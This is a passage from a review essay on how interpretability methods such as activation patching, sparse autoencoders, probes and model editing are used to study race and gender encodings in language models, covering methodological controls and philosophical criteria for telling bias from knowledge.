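| The same direction after the control | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the whole block did not reduce the preference, but patching one direction inside it cut the preference almost in half. The control removed most of that effect, but almost none of the effect of the direction in the residual stream.

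Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* and object that the control can also rule out a good direction. In the linear example, the part of neuron 3's direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. The same calculation gives 2.6 for the misleading direction, which would therefore do better on the control than the good one.

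Patching along a direction normally requires rescaling the remaining part to length 1, which their calculation does not do. They write that rescaling would make the good direction look even worse, but in this example both directions give an output of 5 with rescaling. The control therefore cannot distinguish them, because a network with a single output has only one direction that matters. The example explains how the error arises but is too small to test the control.

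Their objection to the GPT-2 evidence is stronger. In their view, a patch that changes only 4.2% of predictions has failed to find anything, and log-odds can exaggerate its success. If a patch lowers a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025, the log-odds fall by about half but the prediction stays the same. Makelov and colleagues anticipate this objection and argue that several parts of a model often contribute to one prediction, so three patches of this size could together reverse it.

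Wu and colleagues also criticise a second experiment, in which each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts. They recommend training on many examples and testing on others. Nguyen and Tan did this, and their 85% accuracy is much stronger evidence than 4.2%. But testing on new examples cannot rule out an unused pathway, since the misleading patch in the linear network works for any two inputs. It would help to check whether the model could normally produce the patched activations. In the linear network, no input gives neuron 2 a value of 2.

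### Edits that work in many places

Researchers often support a claim about where a model stores information by editing that part of the model and showing that its behaviour changes. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this reasoning on 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, could reproduce. They located each fact with causal tracing, which adds noise to a sentence's subject, such as "Paris", and then restores the original activations. They also edited one MLP block at a time to make the model give a false answer.

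If causal tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best there. The correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13 at layer 6, the usual layer for such edits, and close to zero in most other layers. Tracing explained only 0.1% of the variation in success beyond what the choice of layer already explained.

This may be partly because edits at layer 6 achieved 99% of the possible change on average, which left little variation to explain. Hase and colleagues therefore tried other kinds of edit. Tracing results were related to success when the edit had to restore the correct answer to a noisy prompt, a task that closely resembles tracing, but the choice of layer still mattered far more.

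Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, used probes to choose the 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B that best separated true answers from false ones. Steering these heads with a difference of means made the model's answers more truthful and informative than steering 16 random heads did. This looks like good evidence that truthfulness is located in the chosen heads.

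But the probes and the steering directions came from the same activations, so heads with poor probes also had poor directions. When Wang and Veitch trained the best possible edit for each set of heads, the random heads often did as well as the chosen ones, and both sets did nearly as well as training the whole model. They then tried 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time. Five were each enough on their own, though none of the five had high probe accuracy.

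A trained edit can put new information into an attention head, so its success mainly shows that the head can influence the output. To claim that the model stores an attribute there, a researcher also needs to show that equally trained edits work less well elsewhere. Ahsan and colleagues' amplified patches of gender in OLMo need the same comparison with other locations.

### Features that change between training runs

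A sparse autoencoder starts from random numbers, and a different start can produce different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations and matched each feature in one with its closest counterpart in the other. They counted a feature as shared if its cosine similarity to that counterpart was at least 0.7. When the autoencoders had 131,000 features and were trained on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared. Some of the unshared features still had clear meanings, so a single run can miss features that a person would recognise.

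Other studies have found more consistent features. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found an average cosine of about 0.80 between matched features in Pythia-160M, using sparse autoencoders that keep a fixed number of features active. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 sparse autoencoders on GPT-2 and found that the average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Both studies used about 16,000 features. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap as the number of features grew, so the number of features may explain much of the difference.

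Features that fire rarely are also less consistent between runs. Song and colleagues report an average similarity of 0.51 for the rarest features and 0.96 for the most common. A feature for a small religious or ethnic group would fire rarely in general text, so its presence or absence in one run is weak evidence about the model.

Two runs can learn different features and both rebuild an activation exactly. In the earlier example, the patient's activation (7, 1) equals 5 × (0.6, 0.8) + 5 × (0.8, −0.6), where the first feature responds to Black identity and the second to lung disease. It also equals 7 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1), where neither feature stands for Black identity alone. Both versions use two features, and if the two concepts usually appear together in the training text, little in the training favours the first version.

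Gerasimov and colleagues find evidence of this kind of ambiguity. The features that rarely reappeared were different in each run, but together they covered much the same subspace. Removing them also harmed the model's predictions less than removing stable features did. A researcher who trains several sparse autoencoders can therefore check whether a race feature reappears and, if it doesn't, whether the subspace around it does.

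This check is not easy to run on the public Gemma Scope collection, which Ahsan and Wallace used. According to Paulo and Belrose, its developers started every sparse autoencoder from the same random seed. Agreement between its layers is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent runs.

### Plausible features from random numbers

Even a feature with a convincing description may not come from anything the language model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the parameters of Pythia models with random numbers and trained sparse autoencoders on the randomised models. A second language model then described each feature from texts that activated it. The researchers scored each description by how well a language model could use it to recognise where the feature fires. In the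 larger models, the scores were similar whether the parameters were trained or random.

In the random networks, most features fired on one token or a few, while features in later layers of the trained models responded to more varied words. A random network turns the same word into the same list of numbers, so a sparse autoencoder can find a feature for the word "Black" in a model that has learned nothing about race. Ahsan and Wallace's feature for Black patients is harder to explain this way because it fires on many different words.

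Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and restricted the sparse autoencoder instead, fixing some of its parts at random values or keeping them close to their starting values. The restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for how well descriptions fit their features, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of editing particular facts, the restricted autoencoders scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones scored 0.72.

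They also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four types of sparse autoencoder recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, even though their reconstructions accounted for 71% of the variation in the activations. The features they recovered were mainly the most common ones. Good reconstruction and successful edits are therefore not enough to show that a feature matches a concept in the model.

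### Labels that depend on the text

The label on a feature depends on the texts used to write it. Ahsan and Wallace found a feature in Gemma 2 2B publicly labeled "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs". In hospital notes, it fired on text about replacing heart valves and tubes. Another feature, labeled as being about highway development, fired on words such as "bypass" and turned out to concern blood vessels and dialysis.

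They corrected this by giving Llama 3.1 70B hospital notes that activated each feature and notes that did not, and asking it for a new description. They then checked the descriptions on further examples. A researcher who searched only the public labels for medical terms would have missed both features. Conversely, a feature with a label about an ethnic group in web text might respond to something else in medical notes.

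### What a name carries besides race

A method can work correctly and still find the wrong attribute if the texts it compares differ in more than one way. Lists of "Black" and "White" names may also differ in how common the names are and in the social class and age they suggest. Tokenizers often split a rare name into more tokens than a common one, which changes the activations before the model has processed any meaning.

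Suppose the first number in an activation reflects race and the second reflects social class. The numbers are invented.

| Names | Average activation | Score along (2, −4) |
|---|---|---|
| List of Black names, mostly working class | (3, 1) | 2 |
| List of White names, mostly middle class | (1, 5) | −18 |
| New White name, working class | (1, 1) | −2 |

The difference between the first two averages is (2, −4), so this supposed race direction depends more on class than on race. The midpoint is −8, and the new White name falls on the Black side of it. Testing held-out names from the same two lists would not reveal the error, because those names would differ in class in the same way.

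Nguyen and Tan's race subspace has the same weakness. Comparing it with random subspaces doesn't help, because a direction for class is not random and may well change hiring decisions.

Tonneau and colleagues found racial gaps in opposite directions when they used different cues. Properties other than race may help explain this, but the results do not show which properties are responsible.

The best control is to match the lists on class, age and frequency, then test the direction on another cue. Karvonen and Marks did the second step by applying directions derived from names to college networks. This test makes explanations such as the number of tokens in a name unlikely. It is less effective at ruling out class, because both names and colleges can suggest it.

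### The best of a thousand places

Searching many places in a model makes a strong result likely even when there is nothing to find. Suppose a researcher has one survey value for each of 100 groups and correlates these values with a measurement from each attention head. If the two are unrelated, the correlation for one head will vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.10.

The best of many heads will look much better. If p is the chance that one head stays below a given correlation, the chance that all 1,024 stay below it is

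p × p × … × p = p¹⁰²⁴

This equals one half when p is 0.99932, which corresponds to about 3.2 standard deviations above zero, or a correlation of 0.32. So in half of such searches, the best head's correlation will exceed 0.32 by chance.

| Places searched | Chance of at least one "significant" result at the 5% level | Typical best correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0 |
| 32 | 81% | 0.20 |
| 1,024 | almost 100% | 0.32 |

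The calculation treats the places as independent. Neighbouring layers often hold similar information, so the true inflation can be smaller.

Selecting the best head also exaggerates real effects, because its score is usually partly due to chance. For age with party, the correlation for Robbani's best head fell from 0.74 to about 0.6 in the held-out test.

The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.00005 for 1,024 heads. A researcher can also shuffle the group labels many times and record the best result each time. This method accounts for similarities between heads.

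*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-scanning study in which standard analyses found responses to social photographs in a dead salmon. The paper runs a similar test on BERT with random parameters, using 300 sentences from film reviews. Without a correction for the number of tests, parts of the activations correlated significantly with whether a review was positive.

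A probe on the same random network also did better than guessing. Correcting for many tests would not remove such a result if the words in the reviews really differ, so the trained model should be compared with the random one. A probe can tell "Jamal" from "Greg" in a random network because the two names start as different lists of numbers. A probe on a trained model is evidence of a learned idea of race only to the extent that it does better than a probe on the random one, preferably on names not used to train the probe.

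### Which controls are common

Most studies that probe for demographic attributes now test their probes on held-out texts, and several include a random comparison. For example, Kim and colleagues shuffled politicians' scores, Namazifard and Galke ablated random neurons, and Nguyen and Tan removed random subspaces. These controls are easy to run and catch simple failures, such as a probe that memorises its training texts or an edit that works by disrupting the model.

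Papers correct less consistently for searching many places. Robbani used several corrections, while Lin and colleagues appear to have chosen their settings on the same questions they used for their results. Papers also vary in how much they test across different cues, and few seem to relabel features on the relevant kind of text, as Ahsan and Wallace did.

In research on race, gender and culture, the rarest controls seem to be training sparse autoencoders repeatedly, comparing results with a randomised language model, and testing equally well-trained edits at random places. Song and colleagues describe the instability of features as "often under-reported", and Heap and colleagues call for random networks to become a routine baseline. The computation required only partly excuses leaving these controls out of studies of small models, since Korznikov and colleagues trained each of their sparse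 autoencoders in about 12 hours on a single graphics processor.

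## Whether an encoding counts as bias or knowledge

After controls have ruled out an artefact, a researcher still has to decide whether an association inside a model is bias or knowledge. The usual criteria are whether the association is accurate, whether it exaggerates the facts, whether it is relevant to the task, whether the model uses it and whether it harms anyone. These criteria often conflict. Most apply to what a model does with an encoding in a particular task, so the same encoding can be knowledge in one task and bias in another.

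### Patients who are nearly all women

The patient descriptions that Ahsan and colleagues collected from OLMo are a good test case because real figures exist for comparison. In the US studies they cite, women are about 76% of people with multiple sclerosis and 64% of people with sarcoidosis. In OLMo's descriptions, women are 94% and 98% of the patients, so the association has the right direction but is too strong.

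Odds show how exaggerated the association is more clearly than percentages, which have little room to rise near 100%. The odds for women are the number of women per man, so a 76% share gives odds of 0.76 / 0.24, or about 3.2.

| Illness and group | Real patients | OLMo's patients | Real odds | OLMo's odds | OLMo's odds / real odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple sclerosis, women | 76% | 94% | 3.2 | 15.7 | 4.9 |
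| Sarcoidosis, women | 64% | 98% | 1.8 | 49.0 | 27.6 |
| Sarcoidosis, Black patients | 37.6% | 69% | 0.60 | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| Hepatitis B, Asian patients | 21.1% | 74% | 0.27 | 2.8 | 10.6 |

OLMo isn't unusual in this. Ahsan and colleagues cite earlier work by Zack and colleagues in which 97% of GPT-4's patients with rheumatoid arthritis were women. The real figure is about 66%, so GPT-4's odds of making a patient a woman were about 17 times too high.

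Ahsan and colleagues treat prostate cancer as exclusive to males, so a model that makes every prostate cancer patient male does not exaggerate the association. Colon cancer is common in both sexes, but OLMo made only 8% of colon cancer patients women, so most of that association is wrong.

### How much the sampling adds

Some of the exaggeration may come from the way researchers draw text from a model. Temperature is a setting that makes the choice of the next word more or less random. At temperature T, the odds between two words become

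new odds = (original odds)^(1/T)

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's word probabilities unchanged, and a lower temperature favours the more likely words. Ahsan and colleagues report a temperature of 0.7 for their patching runs. They don't state the temperature for their counts of men and women, but it was probably the same.

If OLMo had learned the real odds that a patient with multiple sclerosis is a woman, sampling at a temperature of 0.7 would raise those odds from 3.2 to about 5.2, making 84% of the patients women. For sarcoidosis, the share of women would rise from 64% to about 69%. Sampling could therefore explain a little under half of the excess for multiple sclerosis, but only a small part of it for sarcoidosis. Removing the effect of temperature from OLMo's answers gives shares of about 87% for multiple sclerosis and 94% for sarcoidosis.

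Sampling also doesn't explain most of the result for race. OLMo's answers fell into five categories (Black, White, Asian, Hispanic and other). A low temperature would raise a group's share most if the other four split the rest equally. Even then, the Black share of sarcoidosis patients would rise only from 37.6% to about 47%, and the Asian share of hepatitis B patients from 21.1% to about 22%.

These calculations assume that a single word choice determines the patient's gender or race. "Ms" or a first name may determine it earlier, and the odds may have differed across the ten prompts. The calculations still show that exaggerated output is weak evidence of an exaggerated encoding. For example, at a temperature of zero, where the model always picks the likeliest word, a model with perfectly accurate odds would describe only women.

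Each of those descriptions would also be defensible by itself. Someone who asks for a description of one typical patient with multiple sclerosis should probably get a woman. The error appears only when someone treats a thousand such descriptions as a representative sample of patients.

### The choice of reference

To measure how much a model exaggerates an association, researchers have to choose a reference to compare it with. For jobs, Shan and Mueller compared a model's race and gender labels with equal shares for each group, but compared its education labels with labour statistics. Their KL score is 0 when the labels match the reference perfectly. Applying the score to multiple sclerosis shows how much the choice of reference matters.

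| Women among the patients described | Score against equal shares | Score against US patients |
|---|---|---|
| 94% (OLMo) | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 76% | 0.20 | 0 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.23 |

A model that reproduced the real figures would count as biased if the baseline were equal shares, but an even split is less accurate than OLMo's exaggeration when both are compared with US patients. A researcher who removed the association completely could therefore report a perfect result using the first baseline or a deterioration using the second.

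Which of the two references is right depends on the purpose. A model that estimates how many clinic places to reserve for women should follow the statistics. A medical school might prefer equal numbers of men and women in its practice cases, so that students learn to recognise the disease in men. That preference would be a moral or educational ideal, which census data could not confirm or refute.

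Population data can also carry the bias that researchers want to detect. Ahsan and colleagues removed gendered words from hospital summaries and then used patching to give each patient a gender. OLMo judged patients to be at risk of depression 3.5 percentage points more often when the patch made them female. Doctors diagnose depression more often in women, so OLMo's answers agree with the records. But if doctors overlook depression in men, the records contain that mistake, and a model that matches the records has learned the mistake too.

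### Associations as part of a word's meaning

Caliskan and colleagues argue that much of what people call bias is what a model learns when it learns a language. They note that in machine learning "bias" means prior information, which any intelligent system needs in order to act. They call a bias "stereotyped" if it comes from parts of a culture known to lead to harmful behaviour, and they call actions based on such a bias "prejudiced". By these definitions, a link between nurses and women is a bias in the neutral sense, and only a decision that relies on it can be prejudiced.

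The strength of an association isn't enough to determine whether it is objectionable. "Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases" found that flowers were closer than insects to pleasant words in word vectors, with an effect size of 1.50. White names from Bertrand and Mullainathan's hiring experiment were closer than Black names to pleasant words, with the same effect size. Few people object to the preference for flowers. The two associations differ in what happens to people when someone acts on them.

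The first version of the paper had a stronger title, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (2016), and the published version dropped "necessarily". In a blog post about that draft, Bryson (2016) argued that if a word's meaning is just how people use it, then prejudice is part of the meaning too. The argument depends on that theory of meaning. A person can distinguish what "nurse" means from the fact that many people picture a woman when they hear the word.

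The argument is a good reason to expect such associations in any model trained on ordinary text. It doesn't excuse decisions based on them, and Caliskan and colleagues don't claim that it does. They recommend explicit rules about acceptable behaviour.

### Tasks that call for treating groups differently

A language model sometimes has to treat groups differently to be correct. US law, for example, lets a synagogue consider religion when it hires an executive director, and requires employers to make reasonable allowances for a hijab but not for a baseball cap, so a model that ignores these differences gets the law wrong. Many researchers nevertheless assume that a fair model would give the same answer whichever group a question mentions. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*. They reviewed 37 fairness tests for language models and found that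 a model that ignored all group differences could do well on 32 of them.

Wang and colleagues divide tests into three types. Descriptive tests have a factual answer, such as which group is overrepresented in an occupation. Normative tests depend on a value judgment, such as who should get a loan. Correlation tests look for associations without specifying whether the answer should match the world as it is or as it should be. One compares how a model completes "The woman worked as" and "The man worked as". More than half of the tests they reviewed were correlation tests. Much of the evidence from inside models also leaves the correct answer unspecified. For example, finding "nurse" on the female side of a direction doesn't show which answer the model should have given.

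They built eight sets of 2,000 questions each. In half of the questions, the right answer distinguishes between two groups; in the other half, it treats them alike. They then computed two scores:

difference awareness = (differences correctly identified) / (questions with a real difference)

contextual awareness = (differences correctly identified) / (differences correctly identified + differences claimed where there are none)

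Suppose a model correctly identifies 600 of 1,000 real differences and claims a difference in 200 of the 1,000 questions that have none. Its difference awareness is 0.60 and its contextual awareness is 600 / 800, or 0.75. Random guessing would score one third on both.

Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on existing fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on tests of difference awareness. Telling models to be unbiased usually lowered their difference awareness. For example, some models that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation then said neither sex was. More capable models were better at telling when a difference mattered, but no better at identifying the differences.

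Readers who reject the values behind the normative questions, which cover topics such as affirmative action and cultural appropriation, will reject the "correct" answers. Wang and colleagues accept this and advise users to choose the question sets that fit their purpose. The factual questions are harder to dismiss, and they alone show that ignoring groups can make a model less accurate. Wang and colleagues also point out that a model has to know that people associate women with shopping to recognise the stereotype.

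Shan and Mueller build relevance into their definition of reducing bias. For a sparse autoencoder feature f and a task T, they want

effect of f on T = 0 when f is causally irrelevant to T

effect of f on T ≠ 0 when f is causally relevant to T

They count demographic information as relevant to labelling names, irrelevant to stereotypes about jobs and sometimes relevant to the education a job requires. Removing an attribute only where it is irrelevant is a better target than removing it everywhere. Judging relevance by task also explains how OLMo's activation for "prostate" can be useful in describing a cancer patient and harmful in choosing a pronoun for a nurse.

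"Causally" is too strong, though. A name is evidence of a person's race but doesn't cause it. Gender is also evidence of occupation, because men and women are unevenly distributed across jobs. Calling gender irrelevant to jobs is therefore a moral judgement about the task, which a researcher has to make before looking inside the model.

### Use and the possibility of error

An encoding can't explain a biased decision if the model never uses it. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) draws on the philosophy of cognitive science to set out three conditions for activations to represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information for its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property. Harding treats these conditions as building blocks for a theory of representation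 and leaves room for other accounts.

In one of Harding's invented examples, GPT-3 takes "she" to refer to the patient in "The doctor told the patient she was unwell", but takes "he" to refer to the doctor when "he" replaces "she". A natural explanation would be that GPT-3 represents the doctor as male, but the answers alone wouldn't prove it.

A successful probe satisfies the first condition. To test the second, a researcher removes the information about gender, leaves other information in place and checks that the output gets worse in a way that fits the change. In Harding's grammatical example, a model correctly continues "the man with the children" with "is". If removing information about singular and plural makes "is" and "are" equally likely, the model was using that information. If the model switches to "was", the edit has disturbed something else. By this standard, if editing a race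 subspace makes a model reject every applicant, that is poor evidence that the model was using race.

To test the third condition, the researcher moves the activation towards the correct value and checks whether the answer improves. In the doctor example, the correct value is unclear because the sentence doesn't give the doctor's gender. It could be an even split or the real share of women among doctors. Harding's method requires a true distribution for comparison, so someone still has to choose which one to use.

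Other writers question this third condition. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that a mostly inaccurate representation can still lead to reliable success at a particular task. For example, a model that represented every nurse as a woman would usually choose the right pronoun. A forum post, *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, raises the more basic objection that a language model that predicts text well is not making an error by its own standards, whatever its activations suggest about the world.

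If 94% of the multiple sclerosis case reports in the training text described women, OLMo's figure would predict the text well but describe actual patients poorly. Harding avoids this problem by having the researcher specify the task first. This is reasonable, but it means that what counts as a mistake depends on the researcher's choice rather than on the model's internals.

In *The Structure of Bias* (2020), the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson defines a social bias by its role in leading a mind from information about someone's group to conclusions about that person. A bias in this sense need not be represented anywhere, because it can lie in how a mind processes other information. A hiring model might favour applicants who resemble past employees and so disadvantage women without representing gender. If a probe found no encoding of gender in such a model, that would not show the model was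 unbiased.

### Who is harmed, and how

*Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) argues that calling something bias is a moral judgement, so researchers should explain which behaviour is harmful, how, to whom and why. Of the 146 papers on bias in language technology that it reviewed, about 32% gave no moral reason for their concern, and 16% gave only a vague motivation or none.

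The survey distinguishes two types of harm. A system causes allocational harm when it distributes jobs, credit or other resources unfairly. It causes representational harm when it demeans a group, shows it in a worse light than others or fails to recognise that it exists. Thirty of the papers surveyed gave allocational harm as a motivation, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Many papers on word vectors cited hypothetical effects on hiring to justify the work but never tested for them.

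Researchers who study activations can repeat this mistake, because a direction inside a model harms no one until it affects the model's behavior. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* makes a related distinction between a system's behavior and the effects of that behavior on people, and counts only the effects as harm.

Suppose a man's symptoms and sex together give him a 20% chance of having multiple sclerosis, or odds of 0.25. A model that took men to be 6% of patients instead of 24% would divide those odds by four and estimate his chance at about 6%. For sarcoidosis, starting from the same odds, the same kind of mistake would divide them by 18 and lower the estimate to about 1.4%. A doctor who relied on the model might not order the right test.

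Nobody has shown that OLMo makes this error, but Ahsan and colleagues tested diagnosis on one case, a 63-year-old with a worsening cough. They used patching to assign the patient a gender and sampled 500 ranked lists of possible diagnoses. The average position of the correct diagnosis differed by 0.24 places between men and women. The difference is statistically significant but small, and a single case can't show whether exaggerated associations caused it.

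An association can also be harmful without being false. In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) had 23 models write roughly 650,000 stories in ten languages. Each prompt gave the main character one attribute, and the researchers recorded which others the model added. They kept an association if it was statistically significant and the added attribute was at least twice as common in stories with the given attribute as in the model's stories overall. This method compares the model with its own average, so accurate associations count too.

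They then asked 247 people in Britain whether each of these associations reinforced a harmful stereotype and, separately, whether it was common in reality.

| Given attribute → added attribute | Average harm rating (1 to 5) | Common in reality, according to raters | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works in agriculture → illiterate | 4.62 | Yes | 5 of 23 |
| Jewish → works in business, finance or law | 3.86 | No | 9 of 23 |
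| Child → student | 1.12 | Yes | 23 of 23 |
| Works in agriculture → owns a home | 1.75 | No | 22 of 23 |

Of the 50 associations with the highest harm ratings, raters considered 26 common in reality and 18 not, and reached no clear verdict on the other six. Most people evidently judge accuracy and harm separately. However, the answers about reality are only the raters' beliefs, and about eight people judged each association.

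The raters were also 90% White and all lived in one country, and Le Jeune and colleagues warn against treating their ratings as moral truth. Having models rate the stereotypes instead would not solve the problem, because they rated stereotypes about age, religion and immigration status as less harmful than the human raters did, and gender stereotypes as more harmful.

### Accurate generalisations about one person

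Philosophers disagree about whether it can be wrong to apply an accurate generalisation to an individual. In *On the Epistemic Costs of Implicit Bias* (2011), Tamar Gendler describes a dilemma for people in a society divided by race. They can ignore real differences between groups and lose information, or they can absorb them and then work to control the resulting associations.

Katherine Puddifoot (2017) replies, in *Dissolving the Epistemic/Ethical Dilemma over Implicit Bias*, that automatic stereotyping often makes judgements less accurate even when the stereotype reflects reality. If so, avoiding it often serves both accuracy and fairness. OLMo's patients give this reply some support, because the model greatly exaggerated a real difference between men and women.

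In *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs* (2019), Rima Basu argues that believing, on the basis of a diner's race, that they will tip badly can wrong the diner even if the evidence supports the belief. In *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment* (2018), Georgi Gardiner considers the belief that a woman at a firm is probably an administrative assistant because most women there are. Gardiner denies that moral concerns change how much evidence a belief needs, and looks for the fault in the believer's wider understanding of the world.

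It is unclear whether a language model has beliefs in the sense these philosophers mean, so their arguments apply more easily to the people and companies that use the model. The dispute still matters for testing because, if Basu is right, a chatbot that guesses a user's job from her gender may wrong her even if its guesses match the labour statistics perfectly. Measuring accuracy would then not be enough, and a researcher would also have to ask whether the chatbot needed to guess at all.

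### Categories that people have constructed

All these comparisons rely on categories such as "Asian" and "female". Shan and Mueller acknowledge that these categories are largely socially constructed and use them only as stand-ins in text. A critic could object that if "Asian" has no natural boundary, there is no true share of Asian patients for a model to match.

The objection goes too far, because constructed categories still affect how people live and how others treat them. Researchers can also count the people in them, though the counts depend on where the boundaries lie. "Asian" can include both a recent immigrant from a country where hepatitis B is common and someone whose family has lived in California for a century. The 21.1% figure may not describe either person well, so a model that matched it could still be wrong about both.

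A model's demographic categories may also differ from those in a census. Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that in English stories the word "Christian" is often associated with working-class Latin American immigrants. An apparent stereotype about religion could then be one about class and migration.

Even the link between prostate cancer and men depends on whether "men" is defined by sex or gender. Ahsan and colleagues chose the word "gender" because models use "male" and "female" ambiguously, and about 60% of OLMo's descriptions put one of these words after "gender". Only people born with a prostate can get the disease, but they include trans women. A model that called every patient "he" would be right about nearly all of them but would misgender the trans women.

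### Applying the criteria together

Whether the attribute is relevant to the decision should be considered first, because even an accurate association is a bad basis for a decision to which it is irrelevant. If the attribute is relevant, how well the model handles it depends on how accurate the association is and whether the model exaggerates it. Blaming a particular encoding requires evidence that the model uses it, and how urgently the encoding needs correcting depends on the likely harm.

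| Association and task | Accuracy | Relevant to the task? | Evidence of use | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer and men, describing a patient | Nearly exact | Yes | An amplified patch from "prostate" makes other patients male | Knowledge |
| Multiple sclerosis and women, writing many realistic cases | Right direction, too strong | Yes | The output is skewed, but patching "Male" works only when amplified | Knowledge with a biased rate |
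| Names and race, advising on a discrimination claim | Mostly accurate | Yes | Not tested | Knowledge |
| Names and race, choosing whom to interview | Mostly accurate | No | Editing the race direction shrinks the gap | Bias |
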